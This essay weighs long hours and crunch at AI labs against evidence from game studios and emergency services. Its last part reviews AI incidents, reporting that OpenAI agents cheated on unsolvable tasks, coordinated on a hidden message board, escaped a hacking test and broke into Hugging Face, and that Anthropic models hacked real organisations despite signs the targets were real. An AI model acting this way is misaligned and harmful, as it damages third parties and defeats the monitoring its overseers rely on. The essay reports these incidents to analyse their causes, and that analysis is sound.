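People who believe their work matters enormously have more reason than others to stay at a lab and argue about a bad test, but they are also more likely to work late into the night. Many people at AI labs, and in the wider community of researchers trying to prevent AI disasters, see long hours as part of taking the problem seriously. Others in that community have tried working this way and think it made their work worse.

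### The case for long hours

Researchers who described their long hours to the Wall Street Journal said repeatedly that they worked them by choice, according to PYMNTS. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said free time goes into research because "you don't want to let ideas go unexplored". Dan Hendrycks, the safety adviser to xAI, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H that many researchers "find great returns working 80+ hours a week". He gave the example of Dawn Song's lab at Berkeley, where the hours intimidate some students from other labs. Song was one of his doctoral supervisors. He thought the hours were fine because her students find the environment suitable. On this view, long hours do little harm if people know what they are joining and can go elsewhere.

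A second argument is that time is short. If AI could become dangerous within a few years, an hour of safety research now may be worth more than an hour in ten years, when many more people will be working on the problem. Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, used this reasoning in 2022 to suggest, without much confidence, that a high level of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. If one of them tries it, burns out and leaves for good, the field has still gained the work they did.

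*Epistemic status*, an essay on the same forum in favour of trying a 60-hour week, adds that people who work more also learn faster, because they get through more rounds of trying an idea and seeing it fail. Its evidence is mainly the habits of very successful people, which can't show how many others worked as hard without success. The essay argues that this limitation matters less if most of the good comes from a few exceptional performers. It still matters a lot to a lab choosing hours for a whole team.

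Small teams also spend less time explaining things to each other. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks pointed out that a team of n people has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to talk. Four people working 80 hours a week and eight people working 40 both supply 320 hours, but the team of four has six pairs and the team of eight has 28. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, describes how much more one person now has to keep in mind. When ChatGPT came out, the stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant had two or three separate steps. Teams now merge and rearrange many intermediate versions of a model, and someone has to know how they fit together.

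A argument less often made in public is that safety staff need to work long hours to keep their influence. If product staff settle a launch at ten at night, safety staff who have gone home can't raise their concerns. Long hours also show colleagues that someone is serious. Erin Reid (2015) interviewed more than 100 people at a consulting firm that expected constant availability. Consultants who openly asked for lighter schedules tended to get worse reviews, while those who quietly worked less and let others assume they worked 80 hours did as well as those who actually worked that much. So safety staff who visibly work less may well lose standing, but Reid's findings also suggest that managers reward the appearance of long hours and can't tell who is working them.

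### The reply from people who tried it

Shlegeris was replying to Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills to people concerned about AI. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she argued that whether it makes sense to sacrifice sleep, exercise and friendships to a problem depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do. Someone who wants to get as much done as possible in the next five hours may do well to skip sleep, but someone planning for a year should probably sleep normally. Working very long hours to pay a mortgage can make sense, because the payments will certainly save the house. When nobody knows what will work, people are better off keeping their general abilities, because they can't tell which ones they will need.

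She thought that AI risk might last for decades and that nobody had a good understanding of how to deal with it. She agreed with Shlegeris that if the whole problem were a single engineering project lasting a year or two, people working obsessively for 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people working 35. But she objected that safety work is subtle and needs people who notice when a plan has stopped making sense and are willing to backtrack.

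Salamon also drew on her own mistakes. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then others would have made her contribution negligible. Thirteen years later she still didn't think this had happened. She had also shelved a major personal goal around 2016 because she thought powerful AI might be close, and later found it hard to care about anything. Her case shows how a sprint with a planned end can become open-ended, though one person's experience can't show how often this happens.

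Lambert's account is closer to daily work on models. He was a competitive rower at university and compares building a language model to training with an elite team, because in both many small efforts add up and nobody knows how well they are doing until they race. He isn't against hard work, and counts himself among the industry's work addicts. But he writes that overwork pushes people into narrower and less creative approaches, and that as he burned out, his writing and his ability to spot technical dead ends declined. Testers need this ability when deciding whether a low score is real.

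Some survey evidence suggests that these experiences are common. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Sixty-eight percent had difficulty switching off from work, 59 percent reported burnout, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample is small, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. The figures also can't show that long hours caused these problems.

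The essay gives a reason to doubt that long hours fully explain burnout. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes make it hard to stop. One person who was already well connected in AI safety burned out quickly at a summer residency, where people talked about AI over lunch, at home and at parties. A cap on office hours would have done little for that person.

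The same essay describes some senior people as remarkably effective in emergencies but much less reliable at ordinary follow-through. This is one person's impression of a summer, but it suggests a real danger for testing, which is mostly ordinary follow-through. Where people admire colleagues who rescue a launch at 3 a.m., they may pay little attention to someone who checks every week that a filter still works.

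### What the years after a sprint are worth

Whether long hours are worth the risk depends largely on how valuable the later years of a career are. *Epistemic status* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who estimated that working harder can often raise people's output by at most about 25 percent. Suppose a researcher who works ordinary hours produces one unit of work a year. With long hours she produces 1.25, but after two years she may burn out and leave.

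A researcher who works ordinary hours produces 3 units of work over three years. Working long hours, she produces 2.5 units in the first two years and another 1.25 in the third if she hasn't burned out. Long hours therefore give her a higher expected output as long as her chance of burning out is below 60 percent, which is surprisingly strong support for Shlegeris's view.

The result changes if AI tools greatly increase what an experienced researcher can do. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a possible case where human expertise multiplies what AI systems contribute, so that each unit of expertise gained today is worth ten times as much later. If the researcher's output in the third year is ten times higher, ordinary hours yield 2 + 10 = 12 units. Long hours yield 2.5 units in the first two years, plus 12.5 in the third if she has not burned out, so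 they produce more on average only if her chance of burning out is below 24 percent.

If AI instead replaces her entirely in the third year, she has no later work to save her energy for, and long hours are the better choice whatever the risk. For people who expect AI to advance very quickly, the case for sprinting therefore depends on whether they expect to be more useful at the end or useless.

This calculation treats all extra work as good. According to *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), people in AI safety should be cautious about working very hard because they are unsure whether some of their work helps or does harm. For example, a technique for controlling a model may also make the model easier to sell. Working more slowly leaves more time to find out, but this helps only if someone uses the time to check.

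A more practical objection to pacing oneself is that it may leave nobody working on the most urgent scenarios. When *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* urged people to settle in for a long struggle, one reader asked whether everyone should then give up on the possibility that AI becomes dangerous very soon. Another asked whether the people panicking about that possibility were doing any real work. Both have a point. Some people in the field can plan for AI becoming dangerous within two years without every organisation doing the same.

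### Whether the hours are really chosen

Psychologists who study devotion to work distinguish two forms of it. Robert Vallerand and colleagues (2003) defined passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that someone likes, finds important and spends time on. People with harmonious passion choose to do the activity and can put it down, while people with obsessive passion feel an internal pressure to do it, often because their self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on it.

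One of the studies followed cyclists in Quebec into the winter, when snow and ice make riding dangerous. Those with more obsessive passion were more likely to keep riding. Later research on nurses in France and Quebec linked obsessive passion to conflict between work and the rest of life, and that conflict to burnout. Harmonious passion was linked to less of both. These studies relied on questionnaires, and nobody has published a similar study of AI researchers. But an AI lab should worry more about staff who can't stop than about staff who work a lot, and most people in the survey couldn't switch off.

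By this definition, a person can choose long hours and still not be free to stop. Nobody orders DeepMind researchers to work on Sundays, but Sewak also said she saw no natural stopping point.

Devoted workers are also easier to exploit. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson (2009) interviewed 23 zookeepers and then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos. Zookeepers are often graduates doing dirty, badly paid work. Those who felt called to the work found it more meaningful and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. They also saw caring for animals as a moral duty, which makes it hard to refuse an unreasonable request. The findings about free time and comfort apply to AI researchers too, but the finding about pay doesn't, because AI researchers are paid vastly more.

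People find it easier to justify treating workers badly when the workers are devoted. In a series of experiments by Jae Yun Kim and colleagues (2020), participants judged cases where a boss made an employee work unpaid overtime or do demeaning tasks that weren't part of the job. They found this more acceptable when they believed the employee was passionate about the work. They tended to assume that a passionate person would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward. Participants also inferred that a badly treated worker must be passionate. So a manager who says "they love it" may be partly inferring this from the long hours.

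Armin Ronacher, a programmer with his own company, argues that founders should not promote 72-hour weeks to employees, whose risks and leverage differ from their own. A lab's chief scientist and a newly hired tester differ in the same way. *Advice to a new EA org employee* warns a recruit to an ambitious organisation which expects AI to advance quickly that it "is not trying to guard you against burnout". The warning is honest, but it leaves the decision about how much to work to the person least able to judge it, since tired people underestimate how impaired they are.

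Long hours look more like a free choice at a lab where some people work 45 hours a week and still get promoted. Elena Verna, in *I'm not doing 996* (2026), writes that talented people with children keep telling her they are hesitant to join AI companies. If the only options are 80 hours or a different industry, people who stay have agreed to the hours without showing that they prefer them. In a LessWrong debate about overwork, one participant who works about 60 hours a week defended 70 as reasonable. They would still bet that a culture that emphasises very long hours reduces a company's productivity, unless the company takes special care to hire people who suit it.

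### Raising problems or excusing shortcuts

Devotion could make someone more likely to report a bad test result, because they care what happens, or more likely to excuse it, because they want the project to succeed. There is evidence for both effects.

Umphress and colleagues (2010) found that employees who identified strongly with their company were more willing to do unethical things to help it, such as exaggerating the quality of its products, if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. However, Packer and Chasteen (2010) found that students who were strongly attached to a group could be more willing than others to criticise one of its norms once they had thought about how the norm harmed the group.

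Whether devotion is compatible with careful safety work probably depends on what people are devoted to. Bunderson and Thompson's zookeepers were devoted to animals, and those with a strong calling held their own zoos to a higher standard and watched management more closely. A tester devoted to preventing disasters has much more reason to stop a launch her company wants than one devoted to the company.

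At AI labs with a safety mission, devotion to safety is hard to separate from devotion to the company, because many staff believe that the company's success is itself good for safety. They reason that a careful lab must stay at the frontier, or careless rivals will set the pace. They may be right. But if every week of delay helps a careless rival, then every check that takes time does some harm to safety as well as to profit, and a tester who wants three more days has to show that her test matters more than the lost lead. The harm from delay is easy to imagine, but she can't know the benefit of the test until she has run it. People can therefore skip a check and sincerely believe that they are being responsible.

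Reasoning about rivals is less dangerous if the lab decides in advance which findings would stop a release and how much testing it needs to look for them. Staff can then argue about rivals before anyone has a launch date to defend. Public dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a mission doesn't silence everybody, but a petition is a poor measure of how often people speak up about a particular test.

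### Crews that go home

Some emergency services combine intense devotion with strict limits on work. American wildland fire agencies, whose work is at least as urgent as a product launch, aim to give crews one hour of sleep or rest for every two hours of work or travel. A normal assignment lasts 14 days, followed by mandatory time off. A commander can allow a shift of more than 16 hours, but has to justify it in writing.

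During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières limited its staff to about an hour at a time in protective suits, even though patients were dying and there were too few beds. The suits were extremely hot, and an exhausted nurse could infect herself while taking one off. The charity also generally sent its international staff home after four to six weeks. Its much larger local staff had no such relief because they lived in the affected areas.

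These limits show that experienced organisations don't regard rest as a lack of commitment. They are weaker evidence that limits work, because fire crews aren't randomly assigned to work without them. Rotation also needs enough trained people to take over. A lab may have only three people who understand its hardest tests, and training more would take longer than a sprint.

Handovers are the main drawback of rotation and the best argument for a small team that never stops, but hospitals have shown that people can get better at them. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard order, with a written summary and a chance for the incoming doctor to repeat the main points. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and the spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study compared the same hospitals before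 and after the training, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

A newcomer who needs an explanation can also help find mistakes. Four people who have held a whole project in their heads for two months probably share some mistaken assumptions, and someone who asks why the hacking test allows only ten attempts may find one.

### When intensity does least harm

A period of crunch does less harm if it has a fixed end. Jack Lightbody (2025), in a blog post on overwork, points out that a team always working at its limit has no spare capacity when it matters most. A team that normally works 45 hours a week can go to 60, a third more, when a test turns up something alarming. A team already working 80 can perhaps reach 90, an eighth more, and will do it badly. So a lab that wants to respond well to emergencies has a reason to keep ordinary weeks short.

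A sprint has to end when planned. If it is extended because the launch slips, or the next one starts before people have recovered, the push is open-ended even if every individual deadline was fixed. The sprints of 90-hour weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly went on for weeks, long enough for the effects of short nights to build up.

Long hours also suit building products better than checking them for safety. *Epistemic status* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who could do the harder kinds of writing and programming for only about five hours a day, although he could work on a start-up "all the time". Will MacAskill, a philosopher, guessed that the first three hours of his day might produce two-thirds of the value of eight. The essay concludes that a 60-hour week is less worth trying for people who do intellectual research. Much of safety testing is this kind of research, and the rest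 often involves watching for rare signals, the kind of work that suffers most from lost sleep. A lab could reasonably let engineers work long hours on a product while keeping the people who read transcripts on ordinary hours, provided it has enough of them to keep up.

This arrangement would make the problem of influence worse unless the rested people have formal power. If a launch can't go ahead without the testing lead's signature, she can influence the decision without being in the office at ten at night, and nobody can treat her absence as consent. The board that investigated the 2003 breakup of the shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

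In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they feared that insulating foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't settle who was right. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew about the objections when he made his decision.

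## Crunch and faulty launches in the video game industry

Game studios have crunched since at least the late 1990s, and anyone who buys their games can judge the result within hours. This makes the industry the closest thing software has to a long public record of crunch. Its launches also resemble those of AI labs. Publishers want a game on sale for Christmas or before the end of a financial year, and moving the date is expensive once they have advertised it. Critics review the game, and the website Metacritic averages their scores on a 100-point scale.

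Studios are secretive about how they work, but their managers and senior developers often publish post-mortems, informal reviews of what went right and wrong on a project. Researchers have read hundreds of these. Cyberpunk 2077 is the failure with the fullest public record, because its developer had to explain itself to investors.

### Cyberpunk 2077

CD Projekt Red, a Warsaw studio, made The Witcher 3, one of the most admired games of its time, during a notoriously bad period of crunch, according to PCGamesN's *CD Projekt promises less crunch on Cyberpunk 2077 than The Witcher 3*. In May 2019, the studio's co-founder Marcin Iwiński promised to do better on Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game set in a future city. In an interview published by Kotaku Australia, he said the studio would push a "non-obligatory crunch policy", under which staff could be asked to work nights and weekends but would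 not have to.

In January 2020 the studio moved the release of *Cyberpunk 2077* from April to September. PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 developers will be required to crunch following its delay* reports that co-chief executive Adam Kiciński, asked on a conference call whether staff would have to crunch, said that unfortunately they would. The studio later postponed the game again, to November 19. At the end of September, Bloomberg obtained an email in which the studio's head, Adam Badowski, told everyone to work their usual hours plus one day each weekend. Den of Geek's *Cyberpunk 2077 Developers Begin Controversial Crunch Schedule Despite Studio Promises* quotes the email, in which he admitted that this was "in direct opposition to what we've said about crunch". The order probably changed little for some staff, since one employee told Bloomberg that they had been working nights and weekends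 for over a year.

Badowski replied that most of the team understood the need and that the studio paid them well for every extra hour. GamesRadar+'s *Cyberpunk 2077 devs reportedly chose to work six-day weeks over delaying the* (2020) reported that the journalist Liana Ruppert had heard from people there that a large majority preferred six-day weeks to another delay. The team worked six-day weeks, but in late October the company still postponed the game a third time, to December 10.

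Critics liked *Cyberpunk 2077* on powerful PCs. In the first week, the PC version had a Metacritic score of 89, compared with 52 on PlayStation and 55 on Xbox, though each console score came from only a handful of reviews (GamesIndustry.biz's *Cyberpunk 2077 developers were updating the last gen version until the very*). On the older consoles, the game crashed often and ran badly. A week after the release, Sony announced that it would remove the game from its online store and refund anyone who had bought it there. Sony did not sell it again until June 2021. CD Projekt later reported refunding about 30,000 copies itself, a tiny share of the 13.7 million sold that year, but this figure excludes refunds from Sony, Microsoft and shops.

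The company's explanations are hard to reconcile. In a January 2021 video, Iwiński said the team had built the game for high-end PCs, planning to adapt it to older consoles later, and had underestimated how hard that would be. He added that "our testing did not show a big part of the issues" players encountered (GamesIndustry.biz's *CD Projekt apologizes again for Cyberpunk 2077 on consoles*). But a month earlier, Kiciński had told investors that management "ignored the signals" that the console versions needed more time (HotHardware's *Cyberpunk 2077 Dev CDPR Admits It Dropped The Ball On Previous-Gen Consoles*). Developers who spoke to Bloomberg after the video also said staff had found many of the common problems but hadn't had time to fix them.

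Kiciński's version deserves more weight than Iwiński's because it is more embarrassing to the people who gave it, and the developers' accounts support it. Both could be partly true, since testers are likely to miss faults on machines they hardly use, and Michał Nowakowski, another executive, said that the company "definitely did not spend enough time looking" at the older consoles. He denied that anything beyond the normal pressure to meet a release date was to blame (Windows Central's *CD Projekt Red admits Xbox One and PS4 Cyberpunk 2077 versions weren't*).

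Crunch probably did not cause the launch's worst problems. The decision to leave work on the old consoles until late came well before the six-day weeks, and those weeks may have made the December version better. Tired programmers may also have added bugs while fixing others, but no public record shows how much each effect mattered. The clearest lesson is that more than a year of overtime by some of the staff did not make up for a schedule that was wrong from the start.

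### Surveys and post-mortems

The Game Outcomes Project (2014), a group of developers and academics, tried to measure whether crunch pays off. In October and November 2014 it asked developers about 120 questions on their most recent project, five of them about overtime. Of 771 people who responded, 273 gave complete answers about a game that had not been cancelled or abandoned. They also rated how far the game had slipped from its release date, its financial return, its reviews, and whether it had met the team's own goals. The Project put each rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

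outcome score = 25 × (delays + financial return + reviews + internal goals).

*Crunch* (Byron, 2016), a follow-up by a member of the group, reports that teams that crunched were generally less successful than teams that crunched little or not at all, and that voluntary overtime was less harmful than compulsory overtime. *Evidence For How To Make Great Games* (Skarupke, 2017), an outsider's analysis that sorts the survey's questions by how closely they tracked the score, puts some overtime questions among the weak factors and others among the strong ones. The strongest factor was whether the team had a stable vision of the game.

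The score is a poor measure of defects. Skarupke lists code review and pair programming among the things that made no difference to it, although reviewers do find defects. The ratings also came from people who already knew how their game had done. The Project concedes that people bitter about a failure may have answered everything more negatively, but argues that this would affect all the answers alike and so could not explain why some factors matter more than others. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who worked weekends for a year on a game that failed may be particularly bitter about the weekends.

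Petrillo and colleagues studied 20 post-mortems in 2009 and found that crunch was a less significant problem than the literature had suggested, according to *A holistic look at requirements engineering practices in the gaming industry* (2018). Studios complained more often about unrealistic scope and features added during development. *Game Industry Problems* (Politowski, Petrillo and colleagues, 2020) reports 927 problems of 20 types in 200 post-mortems from 1997 to 2019. Complaints about crunch declined after 2015, and there were none in 2018 or 2019.

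Crunch had not disappeared, though. In the International Game Developers Association's 2015 survey, 62 percent of developers said their job involved crunch, and 61 percent said their workplace expected it. In its 2019 survey, 40 percent said they had crunched at least once in the previous year. The questions differed, so the actual decline may be smaller than these figures suggest. People who write post-mortems may regard crunch as a normal part of making games.

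Edholm, Lidström and colleagues offer this explanation too in *Crunch Time* (2017). They read 78 post-mortems, 35 of which mentioned crunch, and interviewed five people at four European studios. All the interviewees named deadlines as a reason for crunch, and most also blamed poor planning. Managers rarely ordered it outright. People stayed late because their team leaders did, or because they felt guilty about letting the others down.

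Edholm and colleagues also sorted the crunches by length. In 15 projects crunch lasted most of the way through, and these had the worst effects on the game, including shortcuts that led to more bugs. Ten had one big push in the final weeks, with mixed results. Six had several short bursts of no more than two weeks each, and the reported effects on the game were all good. They therefore recommend short bursts to studios that can't avoid crunch. But six projects is a very small sample, and two of the teams that used short bursts also re-estimated their tasks often and kept their schedules up to date, so good planning may explain both the short crunches and the good results.

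### Troubled projects crunch more

All these studies have difficulty separating the effects of crunch from those of poor planning. One studio in Politowski and colleagues' dataset planned for five people to finish a game in six months, but it took eight people, plus some part-timers, two years. Such a project would probably have bugs even without crunch.

The counts published by Edholm and colleagues show how closely crunch and trouble are associated. Subtracting the post-mortems that mention crunch from the total gives this comparison.

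| Problem reported | 35 post-mortems with crunch | 43 without |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or scheduling | 60% | 35% |
| Excessive scope or added features | 49% | 19% |
| Staffing | 31% | 12% |
| Bugs | 37% | 12% |

Bugs were about three times as common in projects with crunch, but so were staffing problems, and excessive scope was more than twice as common. A large gap in bugs can arise even if crunch does no harm. Suppose 50 of 100 projects are in trouble, and 40 of these crunch, compared with 10 of the 50 healthy ones. Suppose also that 60 percent of troubled projects and 20 percent of healthy ones launch with serious bugs, whether or not they crunch. Then 26 of the 50 projects that crunched would launch with serious bugs, compared with 14 of the 50 that didn't. Even if crunch cut the troubled projects' rate from 60 to 50 percent, the figures would be 22 and 14.

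The Game Outcomes Project argues that poor results can't have caused the crunch in its data, because a game's results come after the work on it. This is wrong for delays, which make up a quarter of its score. For example, CD Projekt Red had already postponed Cyberpunk 2077 once when Kiciński said staff would have to crunch. The Project accepts that some other factor might cause both the crunch and the poor results.

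Red Dead Redemption 2 is the usual counterexample to the idea that crunch ruins games. In October 2018 Dan Houser, a co-founder of its developer, Rockstar, told an interviewer that "we" had worked 100-hour weeks several times that year. He then clarified that he meant a writing team of four people over three weeks, but many other employees told Kotaku they had worked nights and weekends for months. The game scored 97 on Metacritic. DualShockers names both it and Anthem as games with particularly rough development, but Anthem, released a few months later, got poor reviews. Red Dead Redemption 2 might have been better or worse with less overtime, and few studios could have matched its budget. The game shows that heavy overtime doesn't always lead to a bad launch, but not whether it makes one more likely.

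Some studios say they ship good games without crunch. *Combatting Crunch from the Margins* describes two studio heads, one of them David Amor, who had their teams add a buffer of as much as 15 to 25 percent to the schedule. They said this let them deliver on time, within budget and to a high standard. Derek Paxton of Stardock told Gameranx that his studio doesn't crunch because burned-out developers eventually leave the industry, which makes games worse. But Edholm and colleagues list a 2012 game from Stardock and another studio, Ironclad, among the projects with short bursts of crunch. The overtime may have been at Ironclad, or Stardock may have stopped crunching afterwards. Claiming to have abolished crunch is also good publicity for a studio, as it was for CD Projekt Red.

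Comparing the same team in quiet and busy weeks would be a fairer test than comparing different teams. Byron proposes that studios do this, but his formula has a flaw. It divides hours worked by tasks finished, then reduces the result by the percentage of time spent fixing bugs. A lower score is meant to show higher productivity, so spending more time on bugs makes a team look more productive. It would be better to reduce the number of tasks by that percentage. If five people working 40-hour weeks finish 20 tasks in a week and spend 10 percent of their time on bugs, their net output is 18 tasks. If they work 60-hour weeks, finish 27 tasks and spend 25 percent of their time on bugs, their net output is about 20. They would have worked 50 percent more hours to get about 12 percent more done, and this measure would still miss any bugs that nobody noticed.

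### What carries over to AI labs

The causes of crunch probably carry over best from video games to AI labs. AI labs also announce release dates, underestimate how long unfamiliar work will take, and depend on people who don't want to let their colleagues down. Their managers can ignore warning signs as easily as CD Projekt's did. Both industries also risk testing the version that is easiest to test and giving customers a different one.

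Baldur's Gate II, which BioWare released in 2000, suggests a way to keep track of testing during a late push. Edholm and colleagues class it among the games with a final crunch. According to its post-mortem, staff wrote every quest on whiteboards in the hallways and put an X next to each. Pairs of one tester and one designer removed an X only when they were certain the quest worked, and the first pass took about two weeks. Anyone walking past could see which quests still needed checking. A lab could do the same with its safety tests, although it can't list dangers that no one has thought of.

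Bugs in a game are much easier to fix than a dangerous ability in a model. Politowski and colleagues cite a finding that 80 percent of games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, need critical updates. A studio that can send out a patch later may reasonably release a game with bugs that it would once have had to fix first. CD Projekt Red repaired Cyberpunk 2077 over nearly three years, after promising to do so without compulsory overtime, and players now generally think well of the game. An AI lab can also change a model that runs on its own computers, or add a filter, but it can't do either to copies that people have downloaded.

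Patching also depends on someone reporting the fault. Millions of people played Cyberpunk 2077, and angry players posted videos of the bugs they ran into. But someone who discovers that an AI model will help them make a weapon has a strong reason not to report it.

Sony and Microsoft check games before allowing them onto their consoles, and they approved Cyberpunk 2077. Nowakowski told investors he could only assume they had trusted CD Projekt to fix the problems by release. Approving an AI model based on a similar promise is riskier, because there will be no players to reveal on the first day that the developer has broken it.

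## Whether public AI incidents can be traced to crunch

When an AI system misbehaves, the public usually has only the company's own explanation. By contrast, some of the people who made Cyberpunk 2077 told reporters how the faults that buyers saw in the game had come about. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published explanations of AI incidents since April 2025. Several contain evidence of haste or overload, but none establishes that long hours caused an incident.

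### What an account would have to show

Anyone who blames an incident on crunch should show that the people involved were tired, rushed or overloaded, that this led someone to skip a check or do it badly, and that the check, done properly, would have caught the fault.

An incident can be traced to crunch only if the person involved was overworked, the overwork led to a mistake, and the mistake contributed to the incident. Staff at a lab may average 80 hours a week, but the person who made a particular mistake may have just come back from holiday. An exhausted tester may skip a test only because her manager cancelled it. A reviewer may be too tired to read a change properly, but the incident may have come from a fault somewhere else.

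An incident can meet the conditions even if nobody worked overtime. Such an incident supports later deadlines or more reviewers, but not necessarily shorter weeks. The conditions exclude cases where somebody understood the risk and accepted it, a decision that more sleep might not have changed.

### ChatGPT and Grok

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT gush over users' ideas, including bad ones. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

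The testers vaguely noticed the problem, but the people in charge trusted the numbers more. This was mainly a management decision, as the Challenger launch was. Time pressure could have contributed, though OpenAI's explanation didn't mention a deadline. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was giving testers only days with some models, and with another two weeks the testers might have found a way to measure what bothered them.

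At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review. The change told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, so it was deliberate, even though it was made around the hour when people are most prone to errors.

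Even well-rested reviewers can't stop a change that nobody submits for review. xAI had already blamed an employee in February for changing Grok's instructions without approval, so managers had three months' warning that one person could make such a change without approval.

It is harder to judge whether crunch contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in replies to users. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had reactivated outdated instructions for 16 hours. Grok was instructed to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending politically correct people. xAI says the update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7, two days before the company launched Grok 4.

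A late-night change to a live product in a launch week is what one would expect if crunch had played a part, and a short test on provocative posts would probably have exposed the fault. But xAI didn't say who had reviewed the update or whether anyone had skipped a test. Someone had also written those instructions on purpose at some point, however they came back into use.

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users got Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then announced that it would block such edits of real people. It did not explain in January whether any check had been in place or, if so, which one had failed. xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for its image generator since August 2025. CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the generator, and that three members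 of the safety staff had announced their departures around the same time.

If CNN is right, the safeguard was weak because the owner wanted it to be. xAI's failures may still be indirectly connected to its long hours, since a company that prizes speed above almost everything will probably have both long hours and few checks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) got out of a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes. The agents tried to cheat on tasks that were very hard or perhaps impossible, and exploited previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had programs that read its models' reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run them on this test.

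The timeline shows the organisational causes most clearly. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on July 20.

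The incident fairly well meets the condition that a check would have caught the fault. If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27, or kept such tests off for longer after July 5, this attack would probably not have happened. But it might only have been delayed, because the main model had been in training while agents were using the first message board, and could have tried the same thing in the next test.

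There is little evidence that people were tired or overloaded. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 was the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, when few companies have their full staff on duty. But OpenAI has not said how many people were on call or how long they had been working. The responders on June 27 also worked out where the alert came from, which was the difficult part, but wrongly thought it could wait. A well-rested person could have made the same mistake, because signs of hacking look normal in a test that asks models to hack.

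The warnings also failed to reach the right people. The leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't appreciate what the agents' message board meant, although another team had seen it in use more than five weeks earlier. If three groups each had an independent 30 percent chance of misjudging a warning because they were tired, the chance that all three would do so is under 3 percent. A shared cause, such as the lack of a clear rule about whom to tell and who can stop a test, explains all three misjudgements much better. Constant overload would also be a shared cause, and nothing OpenAI has published rules it out.

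OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably a little generous, because the company had already used its knowledge of the incident to make the programs better at spotting such behaviour, but they would very likely have helped. OpenAI had focused them on internal coding and many of its training runs, not on the tests. That was a choice about priorities, though a company with more engineers to spare might have covered the tests too.

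Unsolvable tasks were another weakness that someone could have fixed in advance. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the scale of its training tasks makes it hard to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. This is the closest its account comes to describing overload, but it concerns training, not this test.

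There was also no obvious launch to rush for. The model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the company describes the testing as routine.

Outside readers have reached similar conclusions about the cause. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's concession that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

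The independent investigation can't settle whether staff were overworked, because it set out to understand how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI. Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, while Wijk and colleagues give their period as June 26 to July 13. Either way, they weren't asked about the warning in late May.

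### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and AISI

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth. An outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no access. Anthropic also blames the models, which explained away signs that their targets were real or continued despite them. But it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

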